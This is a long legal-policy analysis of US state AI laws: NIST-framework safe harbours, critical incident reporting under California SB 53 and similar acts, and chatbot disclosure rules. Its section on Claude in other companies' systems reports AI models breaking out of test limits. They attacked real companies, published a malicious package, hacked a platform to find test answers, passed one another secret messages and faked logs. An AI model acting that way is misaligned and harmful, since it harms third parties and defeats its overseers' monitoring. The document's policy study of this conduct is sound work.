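| Ohio, 2018 | Its security programme reasonably conforms to a listed framework | Affirmative defence to tort claims |
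| Tennessee privacy act, 2023 | Its privacy programme reasonably conforms to NIST's Privacy Framework | Affirmative defence to claims under the act |
| Colorado, 2024 | It found and cured the violation, and otherwise complies with a recognised AI framework | Affirmative defence against the attorney general |
| Virginia, 2025 (vetoed) | Its system is "in conformity" with a recognised AI framework | Presumption that it meets related duties |
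| Texas, 2025 | It found the violation, for example through internal review while substantially complying with a recognised AI framework | No liability under the act |

Colorado's 2024 act gave a company a defence if it complied with the NIST framework, discovered the violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, and then cured it. A company that followed the framework but never noticed that its system was discriminating could not use the defence. Baker McKenzie's *United States* and Fryc's *Incentives or Obligations?*, a survey for the Future of Privacy Forum, describe the defence only as one for organisations that comply with the framework.

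Colorado's act also judged a deployer's risk management programme partly by NIST's framework. Having a reasonable programme was one of the duties a deployer had to meet to gain the rebuttable presumption of reasonable care.

Fryc describes the Texas provision as a similar defence, but the Texas defence also depends on how the company found the violation. A company that found it through testing or outside feedback can qualify without following any framework. A company that relies on its own internal review must substantially comply with NIST's companion guide on generative AI or another recognised framework. Because the act's main bans require intent, the defence makes most sense when managers discover that an employee deliberately built something harmful.

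The Ohio act's defence blocks some private lawsuits but leaves the state free to enforce its own laws. The AI measures in Colorado, Virginia and Texas allowed no private suits and gave enforcement to the attorney general, so a successful defence there ends the attorney general's case, the only kind anyone can bring to enforce the act.

The nearest AI counterparts to Ohio's act are the product liability bills that Fryc found in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont. The bills would protect developers from lawsuits if the developers test and audit their systems in line with industry best practices. Unlike businesses under Ohio's act, developers would also have to send the attorney general a data sheet on matters such as training data, foreseeable risks and adversarial test results.

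### Virginia's "associated regulations"

Virginia's House Bill 2094 was worded as a presumption rather than a defence. It provided that a high-risk system that conformed to the NIST framework, or to another recognised one, "shall be presumed to be in conformity with related requirements" in the bill "and in associated regulations".

The bill authorised no regulations and gave the attorney general no general power to make rules, though the attorney general could designate additional risk management frameworks and prescribe the form of one notice. In AGORA's full text of the bill, the phrase appears three times, in the provisions on developers' duties, deployers' risk management and impact assessments. The Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 2094* (2025), a Senate committee draft of 12 February 2025, already contained the phrase, and it remained when the bill reached the governor.

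It might have come from the companion bill on public bodies, one version of which (Virginia General Assembly, 2025) amended a section of the state code that directs Virginia's chief information officer to make regulations. But the sentence as a whole looks more like European product law. Article 40 of the EU's AI Act presumes that high-risk systems meet the Act's requirements if they conform to harmonised standards "or parts thereof". Virginia's sentence has the same structure and uses those three words, while Ohio's act does neither. The Virginia bill's exemptions for minor tasks also closely match the EU act, so the bill's drafters probably had the European text in front of them, though none has confirmed it.

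The presumption has a clear basis in the EU. The European Commission asks standards bodies to write harmonised standards for specific requirements of the law, and the presumption applies only to the requirements a standard covers. NIST did not write its framework to test compliance with Virginia's bill. The bill limited the presumption to "related" requirements but didn't specify which parts of the framework related to which duties.

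The bill also applied the presumption to systems, while the NIST framework mainly describes what an organisation should do. An inspector can measure a toy to check that it conforms to a standard on small parts, but it's hard to see how a hiring model could conform to advice that its developer consult the people it affects.

If following the framework created a presumption that a company had met its duties under the bill, the company could then claim a second presumption, that it had used reasonable care. The attorney general would have to rebut both.

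### Checking controls and checking a process

A safe harbour works best if a court can tell whether a company qualifies for it. Some security frameworks make this fairly easy. The Center for Internet Security's controls, for example, include keeping an inventory of the devices on a network, which an auditor can check. Locke Lord (2018) quotes a report in which California's attorney general treated the 20 controls then in force as a minimum, so that a company lacked reasonable security if it did not implement every control relevant to it.

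Compliance with some of the frameworks on Ohio's list is harder to check. ZwillGen's *Ohio Provides Breach Litigation Safe Harbor to Businesses* (2018) warned that NIST's standards had no standard certification process, so a company might struggle to prove that it conformed. The act's section headed "Reasonable conformance" names the frameworks but doesn't explain how closely a company must follow them, so it gives courts little help. Burgess quotes an opponent of the bill, Mark Abramowitz, who feared that judges would be "wading through hundreds of pages of technical documents" early in a case.

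The AI framework makes this problem worse. It is voluntary and groups its advice under four functions: govern (assign responsibility for AI risks), map (identify the risks in context), measure, and manage (decide what to do about the risks). Each organisation decides how much risk it will tolerate. The framework sets no threshold for compliance, and NIST doesn't certify anyone as following it.

ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard that several of these laws name as an alternative, does allow outside certification. But the certificate covers a company's management system for AI, not whether any particular model treats people fairly.

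In *NIST's Software Un-Standards*, Choi (2025) argues that the vagueness of NIST's recent frameworks reflects its experience with software. Congress told the agency in 1965 to develop federal computing standards. For a decade, it spent most of its budget for this work on writing standards, but it published only 27, many of them on simple matters like magnetic tape and punch cards. NIST has since withdrawn nearly all the standards in the series. Choi concludes that software practice varies too much for one uniform standard of care, and that legislators who write NIST's frameworks into law are in effect endorsing self-governance.

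The landlord from the Colorado example could follow the process and still use a discriminatory score. It could put a manager in charge of AI risk, record that the score may disadvantage some ethnic groups, then measure the pass rates and find that 60 per cent of one group pass, against 36 per cent of the other. It could then decide that the gap is acceptable because the score reduces unpaid rent, write down its reasons and schedule another review in a year.

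The landlord would have a document for each of the four functions, even if it arguably managed the risk badly. The framework contains no figure that the landlord has failed to meet. By contrast, the 1978 federal guidelines on hiring tests used a rule of thumb that each group's selection rate should be at least 80 per cent of the highest group's rate. The landlord's ratio is 60 per cent. The rule is crude and doesn't settle whether a practice is legal, but anyone with the pass rates can apply it.

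The landlord could not have used Colorado's affirmative defence, because it did not cure any violation. It might still have gained the presumption of reasonable care, and under Virginia's bill it could have argued for both presumptions. An attorney general could try to rebut these presumptions with the landlord's own figures.

A defence based on good process also suits data breaches better than discrimination because of who causes the harm. A criminal can break into a company that has taken every sensible precaution, and it seems fair not to make the company pay for the breach. But the landlord harms applicants by using the score as intended, and can stop using it.

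### Do these defences change what companies do?

Supporters of Ohio's act wanted to reward companies for investing in security before a breach. Burgess notes that the act was part of the state attorney general's CyberOhio Initiative and relied on "voluntary action" instead of penalties. A small firm that doesn't know what a court would consider reasonable can choose a framework from the act's list and work towards it. Choi cites Shackelford, Boustead and Makridis, who found that NIST's Cybersecurity Framework was the one most small and medium-sized businesses used, so the act built on a standard that many firms already knew.

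The same argument has some force for AI. Companies that sell in many states benefit from shared terms for describing risk. A company that measures bias is also more likely to find it. Colorado's requirement that companies find and cure the violation rewarded them for acting on what they found.

However, there is little evidence that the defence works in court. Quinn Emanuel quotes a 2018 forecast by Ohio's legislative staff that the act would discourage some lawsuits and help courts dispose of others faster. Counsel Stack, a legal database, lists only two cases related to the Ohio Revised Code's *Safe harbor requirements* (2018), both decided in 2025. Its list may be incomplete, but neither case clearly shows a company winning because it had followed a framework.

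In the Ohio Court of Claims' *Gales v. Ohio Lottery Comm* (2025), the plaintiffs relied on the act, arguing that a defence for reasonable security implied a duty to provide such security. The court disagreed because the act says that it creates no private right of action. In the other case, a negligence claim against the benefits company CBIZ survived a motion to dismiss, according to Bloomberg Law's *CBIZ Benefits Beats Some Privacy Claims in Cyberattack Lawsuit* (2025).

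The defence might matter more in settlement talks, which leave little public record. Crowell & Moring suggests that it can help companies settle early. But no study appears to have measured whether the act led Ohio companies to improve their security. Burgess doubted from the start that the incentive was large enough for smaller businesses. Ohio's experience therefore gives legislators writing AI laws little reason to expect that a similar defence will make companies more careful.

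Legislators could give the framework less weight without ignoring it. Fryc explains that courts already accept industry standards as evidence of reasonable care, even without a statute, but do not treat advisory guidelines as conclusive. Some courts have allowed punitive damages against manufacturers that met industry standards but knew of a remaining danger and failed to warn people. A judge taking that approach could credit the landlord for measuring the gap and still hold it responsible for leaving the score in place.

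### The framework in 2026

The AI framework is still voluntary in 2026, and states differ on whether to write it into law. Colorado's working group removed the references to outside standards from its proposed revision, and the act that followed dropped the risk management programme. Texas's provision is in force. Washington's House Bill 2157 would presume that companies comply if they follow the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001, much as Virginia's bill would have. New York's Senate Bill 1169 would require companies to have a risk management policy that conforms to the NIST framework or another standard the attorney general designates.

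The content of the framework may also change. In July 2025 the Trump administration told NIST in its AI Action Plan to revise the framework and remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. It is uncertain how much of the framework's advice on harmful bias would remain. Virginia's presumption would have applied to the "latest version", so a federal agency could have changed what a company had to do about discrimination without a vote by the state legislature.

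## Reporting AI incidents: what was taken from breach notification

NIST's framework gives advice on managing risks before anything goes wrong, while several AI laws also require a company to notify the state afterwards. The legislative documents mostly point to medicine's systems for reporting side effects and equipment failures as the model for this duty, rather than to the breach notification laws that every state already has. MS Law Group's *Illinois takes aim at frontier AI* observes that anyone familiar with breach notification laws "will recognize the structure" of the reporting duty in Illinois's new AI act, but similar structure is weak evidence of copying.

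Colorado's 2024 AI act required companies to report algorithmic discrimination. Three other state laws cover frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained using more than 10^26 computing operations. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, was the first of the three. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's Senate Bill 315 take effect on 1 January 2027.

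### Five reporting duties

Under SB 53, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, according to the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) allows 72 hours, and that period can start before discovery, when the developer has learned enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. Hoodline's *Illinois puts big AI on the hot seat with tough new safety law* (2026) describes the same test in Illinois.

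| Law | Trigger | Clock | Recipient | Content | Publicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California breach law | An unauthorised person acquires residents' unencrypted personal information | 30 days from discovery | Each affected resident, and the attorney general if there are more than 500 | What happened, which data, and what the resident can do | Victims receive it, and the attorney general posts a copy online |
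| Colorado AI act, 2024 | Discovery that a high-risk system has caused algorithmic discrimination | Without unreasonable delay, and within 90 days | Attorney general; developers must also tell known deployers | The discovery or, from developers, the risks of discrimination | No duty to tell the people affected |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority in the 24-hour cases | Date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use | Exempt from the open records law; anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
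| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incident, defined as in California | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief; 24 hours as in California | An office in the Department of Financial Services; a suitable authority in the 24-hour cases | As in California | Exempt from the open records law; anonymised yearly summary from 2028 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Emergency management agency and attorney general | As in California | Yearly report from 2029 |

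A breach notice goes to the person at risk, but none of the four AI laws requires the company to tell the people its system affected. The reports go to officials, and in California and New York the public can't request them.

California's SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report incidents, but the state can fine only large ones, with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*. A smaller developer that hid an incident would break the law without risking a fine under it.

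### Where the clocks come from

The 72-hour limit is best known from the GDPR, which gives a controller that long to tell its regulator about a breach of personal data. A 2022 federal law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure also uses 72 hours, starting when the company reasonably believes that an incident has occurred. New York's Department of Financial Services gives banks and insurers 72 hours to report a cybersecurity incident after they determine that one has occurred. RAISE uses both tests, determination and reasonable belief, and its reports go to the same department, so its drafters may have adapted the department's rule for banks.

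RAISE's 72-hour limit probably came from California's Senate Bill 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, rather than from the Department of Financial Services' rule. The California bill set the limit in nearly the same words and, according to LegiPlex's summary, would have required developers to report "each artificial intelligence safety incident". RAISE already had the limit when the New York legislature passed it in June 2025, before anyone had chosen the department to receive the reports. Later amendments added the word "determination", which may have come from the department's rule.

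New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, nearly removed the 72-hour limit. She reportedly threatened to veto RAISE unless legislators replaced its entire text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The compromise used much of California's wording. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that Hochul had proposed 15 days and a duty to report only incidents that had definitely happened, but legislative leaders kept the 72 hours and the reasonable-belief test.

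New York got a shorter reporting deadline than California, but in exchange it gave up a broader definition of what must be reported. The original RAISE Act covered events that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", according to Willkie (2025). Under California's definition, which replaced it, most events don't count until someone has been hurt, so companies will have to report fewer incidents than under the original act.

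California's 15-day deadline also has counterparts elsewhere. European rules on medical devices and high-risk AI systems set 15 days as the general limit for reporting serious incidents, and American drug makers have 15 days to report serious, unexpected side effects. Some documentary evidence links California's reporting duty to such rules, though not the 15-day figure itself. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) discusses the duty under the heading "Adverse Event Reporting", a term from medicine. It attributes the idea to a group of experts that Newsom convened after his veto. Their report had pointed to government systems that collect reports of "medical complications, equipment malfunctions, near misses".

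The bill's sponsors gave the same origin for the reporting duty. In the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), they quote the experts' recommendation of "an adverse event reporting system" and say that SB 53 "takes exactly this approach". Neither document mentions breach notification when discussing the duty or explains why the limit is 15 days.

The committee added the 24-hour rule after comparing California's 15-day deadline with New York's 72-hour deadline. It asked whether the attorney general, who was then to receive the reports, was the right official to respond to an imminent threat, and concluded that law enforcement could act faster. The Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) describes the Illinois act as modelled on the California and New York laws.

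Colorado's 2024 AI act is the closest in wording to breach notification law. A deployer had to report discrimination "without unreasonable delay, but no later than ninety days after" discovering it. The state's breach law, in the same article of the code, uses almost the same wording but allows thirty days. Connecticut's breach law allowed ninety days until 2021, and Colorado's AI act was modelled on a Connecticut bill. These similarities make borrowing plausible, but the wording is common in American statutes and no drafter has confirmed where it came from.

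### Discrimination without a date

A data breach happens on a particular day or over a particular period. The company can usually count the affected records and find out whose they are. Colorado's reporting duty relied on there being a similar moment, when a deployer discovers that its system has caused discrimination.

The landlord in the Colorado example might never reach that moment. Its tenant-screening score passes 60 per cent of one ethnic group and 36 per cent of another. After the first twenty applicants from each group, the landlord would have accepted about twelve from one and seven from the other, a gap that could easily be due to chance. After 500 from each group, chance would no longer be a plausible explanation, though the score had been equally unfair from the start.

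Even with the figures, the landlord could deny that it had discovered anything reportable, because only unlawful discrimination counted and a court could take years to decide whether the gap was unlawful. A company whose customer database is stolen can't make that argument, because the theft itself triggers the duty to notify.

The developer's duty suited this kind of harm better. It applied if the developer's own testing showed that a system was "reasonably likely" to have caused discrimination, or if a deployer sent it a credible report. But it still depended on someone running the test. If the drafters took the discovery trigger from breach law, they copied an error. There will probably never be reports to show how it worked, because the attorney general did not enforce the act in the summer of 2026 and the replacement has no such duty.

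### What counts as a critical safety incident

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident in four limbs, three of which require actual harm.

One part of the definition covers a model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds. Anyone with a copy of them can run the model. Unauthorised access to the weights, or their modification or theft, counts as an incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* notes that late amendments added this condition. The July 2025 version of the bill lacked it, so the intrusion itself would have triggered reporting, much as it does under a breach law.

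The amendment removes most of the provision's value. Copying a file injures nobody, and if the thief later uses the model to plan an attack, the developer may never learn of the connection. A developer that discovered the theft of its most dangerous model would therefore have no duty under this provision to report it to California.

Another limb covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

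- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

By the time an event meets this test, the state will probably already know about it. Officials could still learn from a report which model was involved and how.

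Loss of control of a model is also a critical safety incident, but only if it causes death or bodily injury. The July version of the bill also covered financial and property damage. The act doesn't define "loss of control", so developers must decide for themselves what it covers. For example, they must decide whether a model that exceeds its instructions is out of control or just badly instructed.

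The deception limb is the only one that requires no injury or damage. It applies when a model uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and it must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. The risk requirement was another late addition.

The part of the duty that covers deception is easy to overlook. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for an August 2026 hearing, leaves it out and describes the duty as covering incidents that result in death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage.

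The 24-hour rule has the same weakness, because it applies only when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In 2025, the committee's example of an emergency was a developer detecting that its model had helped to create a bioweapon. If nobody has released the weapon, it has not yet caused harm, so this is a critical safety incident only if the model also deceived its developer. Otherwise, SB 53 would not require the developer to notify anyone.

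None of this comes from breach notification. Breach laws such as California's require notice when a thief obtains the data, whether or not he ever uses it. SB 53 would require earlier warnings if it had copied that feature.

### Claude in other companies' systems

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and hacked another company. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its cybersecurity test runs and found that its Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the tests asked Claude to find hidden information by breaking into a fictional target. The instructions said that Claude had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that ran the test environment.

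In one test, the fictional company shared its name with a real company's web domain. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs, taking credentials and reaching a database with several hundred rows of production data. In all four runs, it identified the system as real and continued the attack.

In another test, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, Python's public package registry. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it during the hour or so it was available. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware, and Claude used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure.

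In the third break-in, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real. Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in September.

None of the cases appears to meet SB 53's definition. Nobody stole or altered Claude's weights, and Anthropic found that no model had copied itself out of the test environment. The loss-of-control part of the definition requires death or injury, and Anthropic reported neither, so that part doesn't apply however broadly a court might read "loss of control".

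The catastrophic risk limb fits in one respect, because the models carried out something very like a cyberattack with no human supervising each step. But the known damage, such as stolen credentials and access to a few hundred rows of data, is far below the act's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion.

The deception limb fails for a different reason, which is that Claude does not seem to have deceived Anthropic. The company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) judged the models' behaviour misaligned and reckless, but found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. The act does exclude some evaluations, but only those designed to make a model deceive its developer. A hacking test has another purpose, so KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* overstates the exclusion when it reports that the act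 "expressly excludes" the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

OpenAI's incident comes closer to the definition. Its models found an unknown software flaw, used it to reach the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to their test. About 700 agents took part in the attack. According to Mission Local, an investigation by the research organisation METR found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs.

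Faking a log is a deceptive technique against monitoring in any ordinary sense. Whether OpenAI had to report it would then depend on whether the behaviour demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. One can reasonably argue that it did, because the models could find new software flaws, break into another company and hide some of what they were doing.

Jonathan Snow, an official at the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), told legislators on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. After METR's findings came out later that month, a Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local that the act was never meant to cover all cybersecurity incidents at AI companies. That is true, but it doesn't settle whether the faked logs met the act's deception criterion.

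### What the state learned, and when

Anthropic says it notified the firm running the tests, the three affected organisations and the PyPI team. Its account mentions no report to California, and Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover the incidents. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic reported voluntarily, because such filings are confidential. According to KQED, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities about the Hugging Face attack. The public learned what had happened mainly because the companies chose to publish it.

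The dates suggest that late discovery was a bigger problem than the length of the reporting deadline. Anthropic identified its first three incidents on 24 July and contacted the organisations on 27 July. If the incidents had been reportable, a 72-hour limit would have expired that day and a 15-day limit on 8 August. But the earliest incident was in April, about three months before anyone at Anthropic knew of it, and a deadline that starts on discovery gives a company no reason to look for incidents.

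California's breach law may have applied even though its AI law did not. If the database that Claude Opus 4.7 reached held residents' unencrypted personal information, and the model acquired it, the company that owned the data had to notify those residents. Anthropic has not said what the rows contained. The company had not noticed the intrusion until Anthropic contacted it. Anthropic would have no duty to the residents under the breach law, even though its model broke in.

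### Do breach laws reduce harm?

Breach notification has a longer record than AI reporting, so it offers some evidence of what a reporting duty can achieve. The best-known study is *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011). Because states adopted their breach laws in different years, the study compares changes in identity theft between states that had a law and states that did not yet have one. It uses complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009 and controls for lasting differences between states and for national trends.

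"Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?" (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) found that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1 per cent on average. An earlier version of the study, with fewer years of data, had found no statistically significant effect.

The complaint data are weak because many victims never complain to the commission, and many don't know how the thief got their details. A breach notice may also prompt people to check their accounts and complain, which would hide some of the benefit. The comparison between states is imperfect too, because a national company that has to notify its Californian customers may also improve its security in states without a law. The true effect could therefore be larger than 6.1 per cent, but the study can't show this.

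Later work also points to small effects. *More Than a Suspect* (Bisogni and Asghari, 2020) examined breaches and identity theft from 2005 to 2017 and found that breach laws slightly reduced identity theft. It also found that security specialists learned more about breaches when attorneys general published the notices. *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* (Greenwood and Vaaler) found no evidence that the laws had reduced the number or size of breaches.

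These results are of little help in predicting the effect of SB 53. A breach law can reduce harm because victims protect themselves, and because companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a public notice. A confidential report to an emergency office does not alert victims or embarrass the company, so its benefit depends on what officials do with it. If Bisogni and Asghari are right about publication, the closest parallel for AI is that other developers could learn from the reports, provided that the state releases enough detail.

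### The case for the template

A familiar reporting process still has advantages. Large technology companies already have staff and procedures for meeting 72-hour deadlines after a cyberattack. SB 53 requires only a short description at first and lets developers amend their reports later, so they can file before they finish investigating.

Keeping reports confidential may make developers more candid, since competitors can't read them, and it avoids publicly describing unrepaired weaknesses, which could help attackers. To limit duplicate reporting, California and New York can both let a developer comply by meeting a federal reporting standard that is at least as strict, although New York still requires a copy of each report.

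Above all, reports can build a record of AI incidents. California's experts argued that collecting incidents from developers and users "reduces information asymmetries between government and industry". *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, similarly presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy while the risks are uncertain.

That argument is sound, but it supports a broader reporting trigger than the one California enacted. The experts' examples of useful reports included near misses, and SB 53 excludes most of them. A hospital that reported only the equipment failures that killed or injured patients would miss many chances to prevent further harm.

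OpenAI, which had not supported SB 53 before Newsom signed it, asked California in August 2026 to extend the act to models in training and testing. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that developers would have to monitor such models for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise its confidential information. All three break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July would probably qualify. The monitoring duty would also address the three-month delay, since a company could no longer avoid discovering an incident by failing to monitor its models.

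The proposal would bring SB 53 closer to breach notification, because an intrusion would have to be reported even if it injured nobody. It could also produce many reports of minor events. Developers would have to report a model that guesses one weak password as well as one that breaks into a hospital network, so officials would need a way to sort the reports. When an earlier version of the bill assigned the reports to the attorney general, the state's Department of Justice estimated that its share of the work, including enforcement, would require eight staff and about $2 million a year.

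OpenAI made its request in the last days of the legislative session. According to *Trust but Verify* in November, California's remaining tasks still included making sure that the state receives enough information about serious incidents.

It is also hard to tell whether developers comply with the existing duty. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The Cal OES page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, which links to the portal where developers and the public can file reports, gives no figures. The office's first annual summary is due from 1 January 2027. The summary will cover only critical safety incidents the office has reviewed, so if the break-ins of 2026 did not qualify, it could show zero incidents for the year those break-ins came to light.

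## Chatbot laws: disclosure rules from consumer protection

Chatbot laws require a company to tell users something, usually that they are talking to software, whereas SB 53 requires developers to report incidents to officials, and users may never hear about them. California's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018), passed four years before ChatGPT's release, prohibits using a bot online "with the intent to mislead the other person about its artificial identity" if the aim is to deceive that person about the message's content in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. Anyone who discloses the bot is not liable.

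### A hidden bot as false advertising

California's bot law is in the same part of the state code as its False Advertising Law. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1001* (2018) describes the False Advertising Law and the state's unfair competition law as the existing rules on the subject. Legislators evidently saw a hidden bot as a kind of deceptive business practice, although the committee did not identify any wording as borrowed. The bot law has no penalties of its own, but the unfair competition law covers any unlawful business practice, so prosecutors and customers who lost money can presumably use it against a company with a hidden bot.

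The bill's author, Senator Hertzberg, was at least as worried about politics. He described fake accounts that spread false news, inflate celebrities' followings and make a fringe opinion look popular.

The draft before the committee was much more specific than the law that passed. It defined a bot partly by whether "a reasonable natural person" could tell that it was artificial. It required written notices to stand out by their size, type, colour or surrounding symbols, and video notices to stay on screen for at least four seconds. It gave large platforms 72 hours to deal with a user's report of a suspected bot. The state's Chamber of Commerce and several technology trade groups opposed the bill. The committee proposed presuming an intent to mislead whenever nobody disclosed the bot.

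None of these provisions survived. A prosecutor now has to prove both an intent to mislead a person about the bot's identity and a purpose of deceiving that person about the message. *California AB 410* (2025) proposed updating the law for generative AI, but *Business and Professions Code section 17941* still has the 2018 wording.

### The same phrases in later laws

Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024, Maine's chatbot law of 2025 and California's Senate Bill 243 (SB 243) of 2025 all require disclosure without proof of intent. SB 243 covers companion chatbots, which simulate a continuing relationship with the user.

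| Law | When the company must disclose | Who must be misled | Form of notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, 2018 | It wants to escape liability for a deceptive bot | Nobody, but the bot's user must intend to mislead | "Clear, conspicuous, and reasonably designed to inform" |
| Utah, 2024 | A customer asks; licensed professionals must disclose at the start | Nobody | Clear and conspicuous if a customer asks |
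| Maine, 2025 | A bot deals with a consumer in trade and might pass for human | A consumer, potentially | Clear and conspicuous |
| California SB 243, 2025 | A companion chatbot might pass for human, or the operator knows that the user is a minor | A reasonable person, except where the user is a known minor | Clear and conspicuous |

Maine's law is the closest to ordinary consumer protection. According to DLA Piper (2026), a plaintiff does not have to prove that the bot misled or injured anyone.

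The shared phrases are weak evidence that these laws copied one another. "Clear and conspicuous" has long been a standard term in American advertising and credit law, and the reasonable person is just as familiar. Under the Federal Trade Commission's 1983 policy statement on deception, the test is whether a practice is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably. Europe has a similar test. *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024) explains that a chatbot's makers must ensure that it identifies itself unless its nature is obvious to a "reasonably well-informed, observant, and circumspect person".

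A more unusual phrase is better evidence of copying. Steptoe's *2026 State Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) describes a failed Illinois bill, Senate Bill 3601, that would have required businesses to disclose their use of AI "if asked or prompted" by the customer, with a stricter rule for licensed professionals. Utah's act has the same condition and also has a stricter rule for licensed professionals, so the Illinois drafters probably used it or a text based on it, though no drafter has confirmed this.

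A disclosure rule can be unclear even when its wording is familiar. *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2025), a report from the American Civil Liberties Union and Brown University, cites a 2025 study which found that AI laws' definitions of "clear and conspicuous" are sometimes unclear themselves. Pham and colleagues also mapped how the defined terms in a federal privacy bill depend on one another. The definition of "clear and conspicuous" relied on no other defined term, and they treat this as a reason to check whether a term needs more detail. The draft of California's bot law had included such detail, but the legislature removed it.

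Rules on labelling AI-generated content are similarly divided. *AI Watermarking* (2026) found that 26 legislative documents set qualitative requirements for disclosures, such as being easy to notice, and 25 set specific ones, with some documents setting both. Another 7 set none.

### What a person can do with the truth

Disclosure rules are based on the assumption that people who know the truth can protect themselves. Shoppers can ignore an enthusiastic review if they know a bot wrote it, and voters can discount a thousand identical posts if they know the posts came from bots. In both cases the harm comes from a false belief, so correcting the belief should prevent it.

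Strong evidence shows that customers react when a sales chatbot is disclosed. *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive sales calls from chatbots or human workers. Chatbots that weren't identified as such sold as much as proficient workers did. When the chatbot was disclosed before the conversation, purchases fell by almost 80 per cent. Customers were curter with it and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. The experiment doesn't show that disclosure led to better decisions, since the chatbot was equally competent either way.

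Labels seem to be less effective against persuasion. Gallegos and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policy. Some participants were told that an AI had written the message, some were told that a human expert had, and some saw no label. Nearly 95 per cent of those who saw a label believed it, yet the labels did not significantly change how much the messages shifted people's views. This casts doubt on the half of California's bot law that deals with votes, although a short message in a survey differs from a network of fake accounts.

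Companion chatbots fit the theory even less well. Suppose a sixteen-year-old spends three hours every night talking to a companion chatbot he chose from a list of AI characters. He has never thought it was human. He has stopped seeing his friends, and when he mentions hurting himself, the chatbot agrees that nobody else understands him. He learns nothing from a notice that he is talking to software. He may even confide in the chatbot because it is software and can't gossip about him at school.

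Real cases have this feature too. Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (2026) describes the death by suicide of Adam Raine, a California teenager who had received advice from ChatGPT, which its maker openly sells as AI. Tech Policy Press' *A UX design perspective on improving AI safety* (2026) argues that "a disclosure is no longer enough" once a conversation starts heading towards a bad outcome.

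Research on dependence supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Fang and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks, knowing it was a chatbot. Those who used it more each day reported more loneliness and more dependence on it, and socialised less. Heavy use may not have caused the loneliness, since lonely people may use chatbots more. But knowing that ChatGPT was software did not rule out dependence. None of these three studies tested the repeated reminders that many chatbot laws now require in companion apps.

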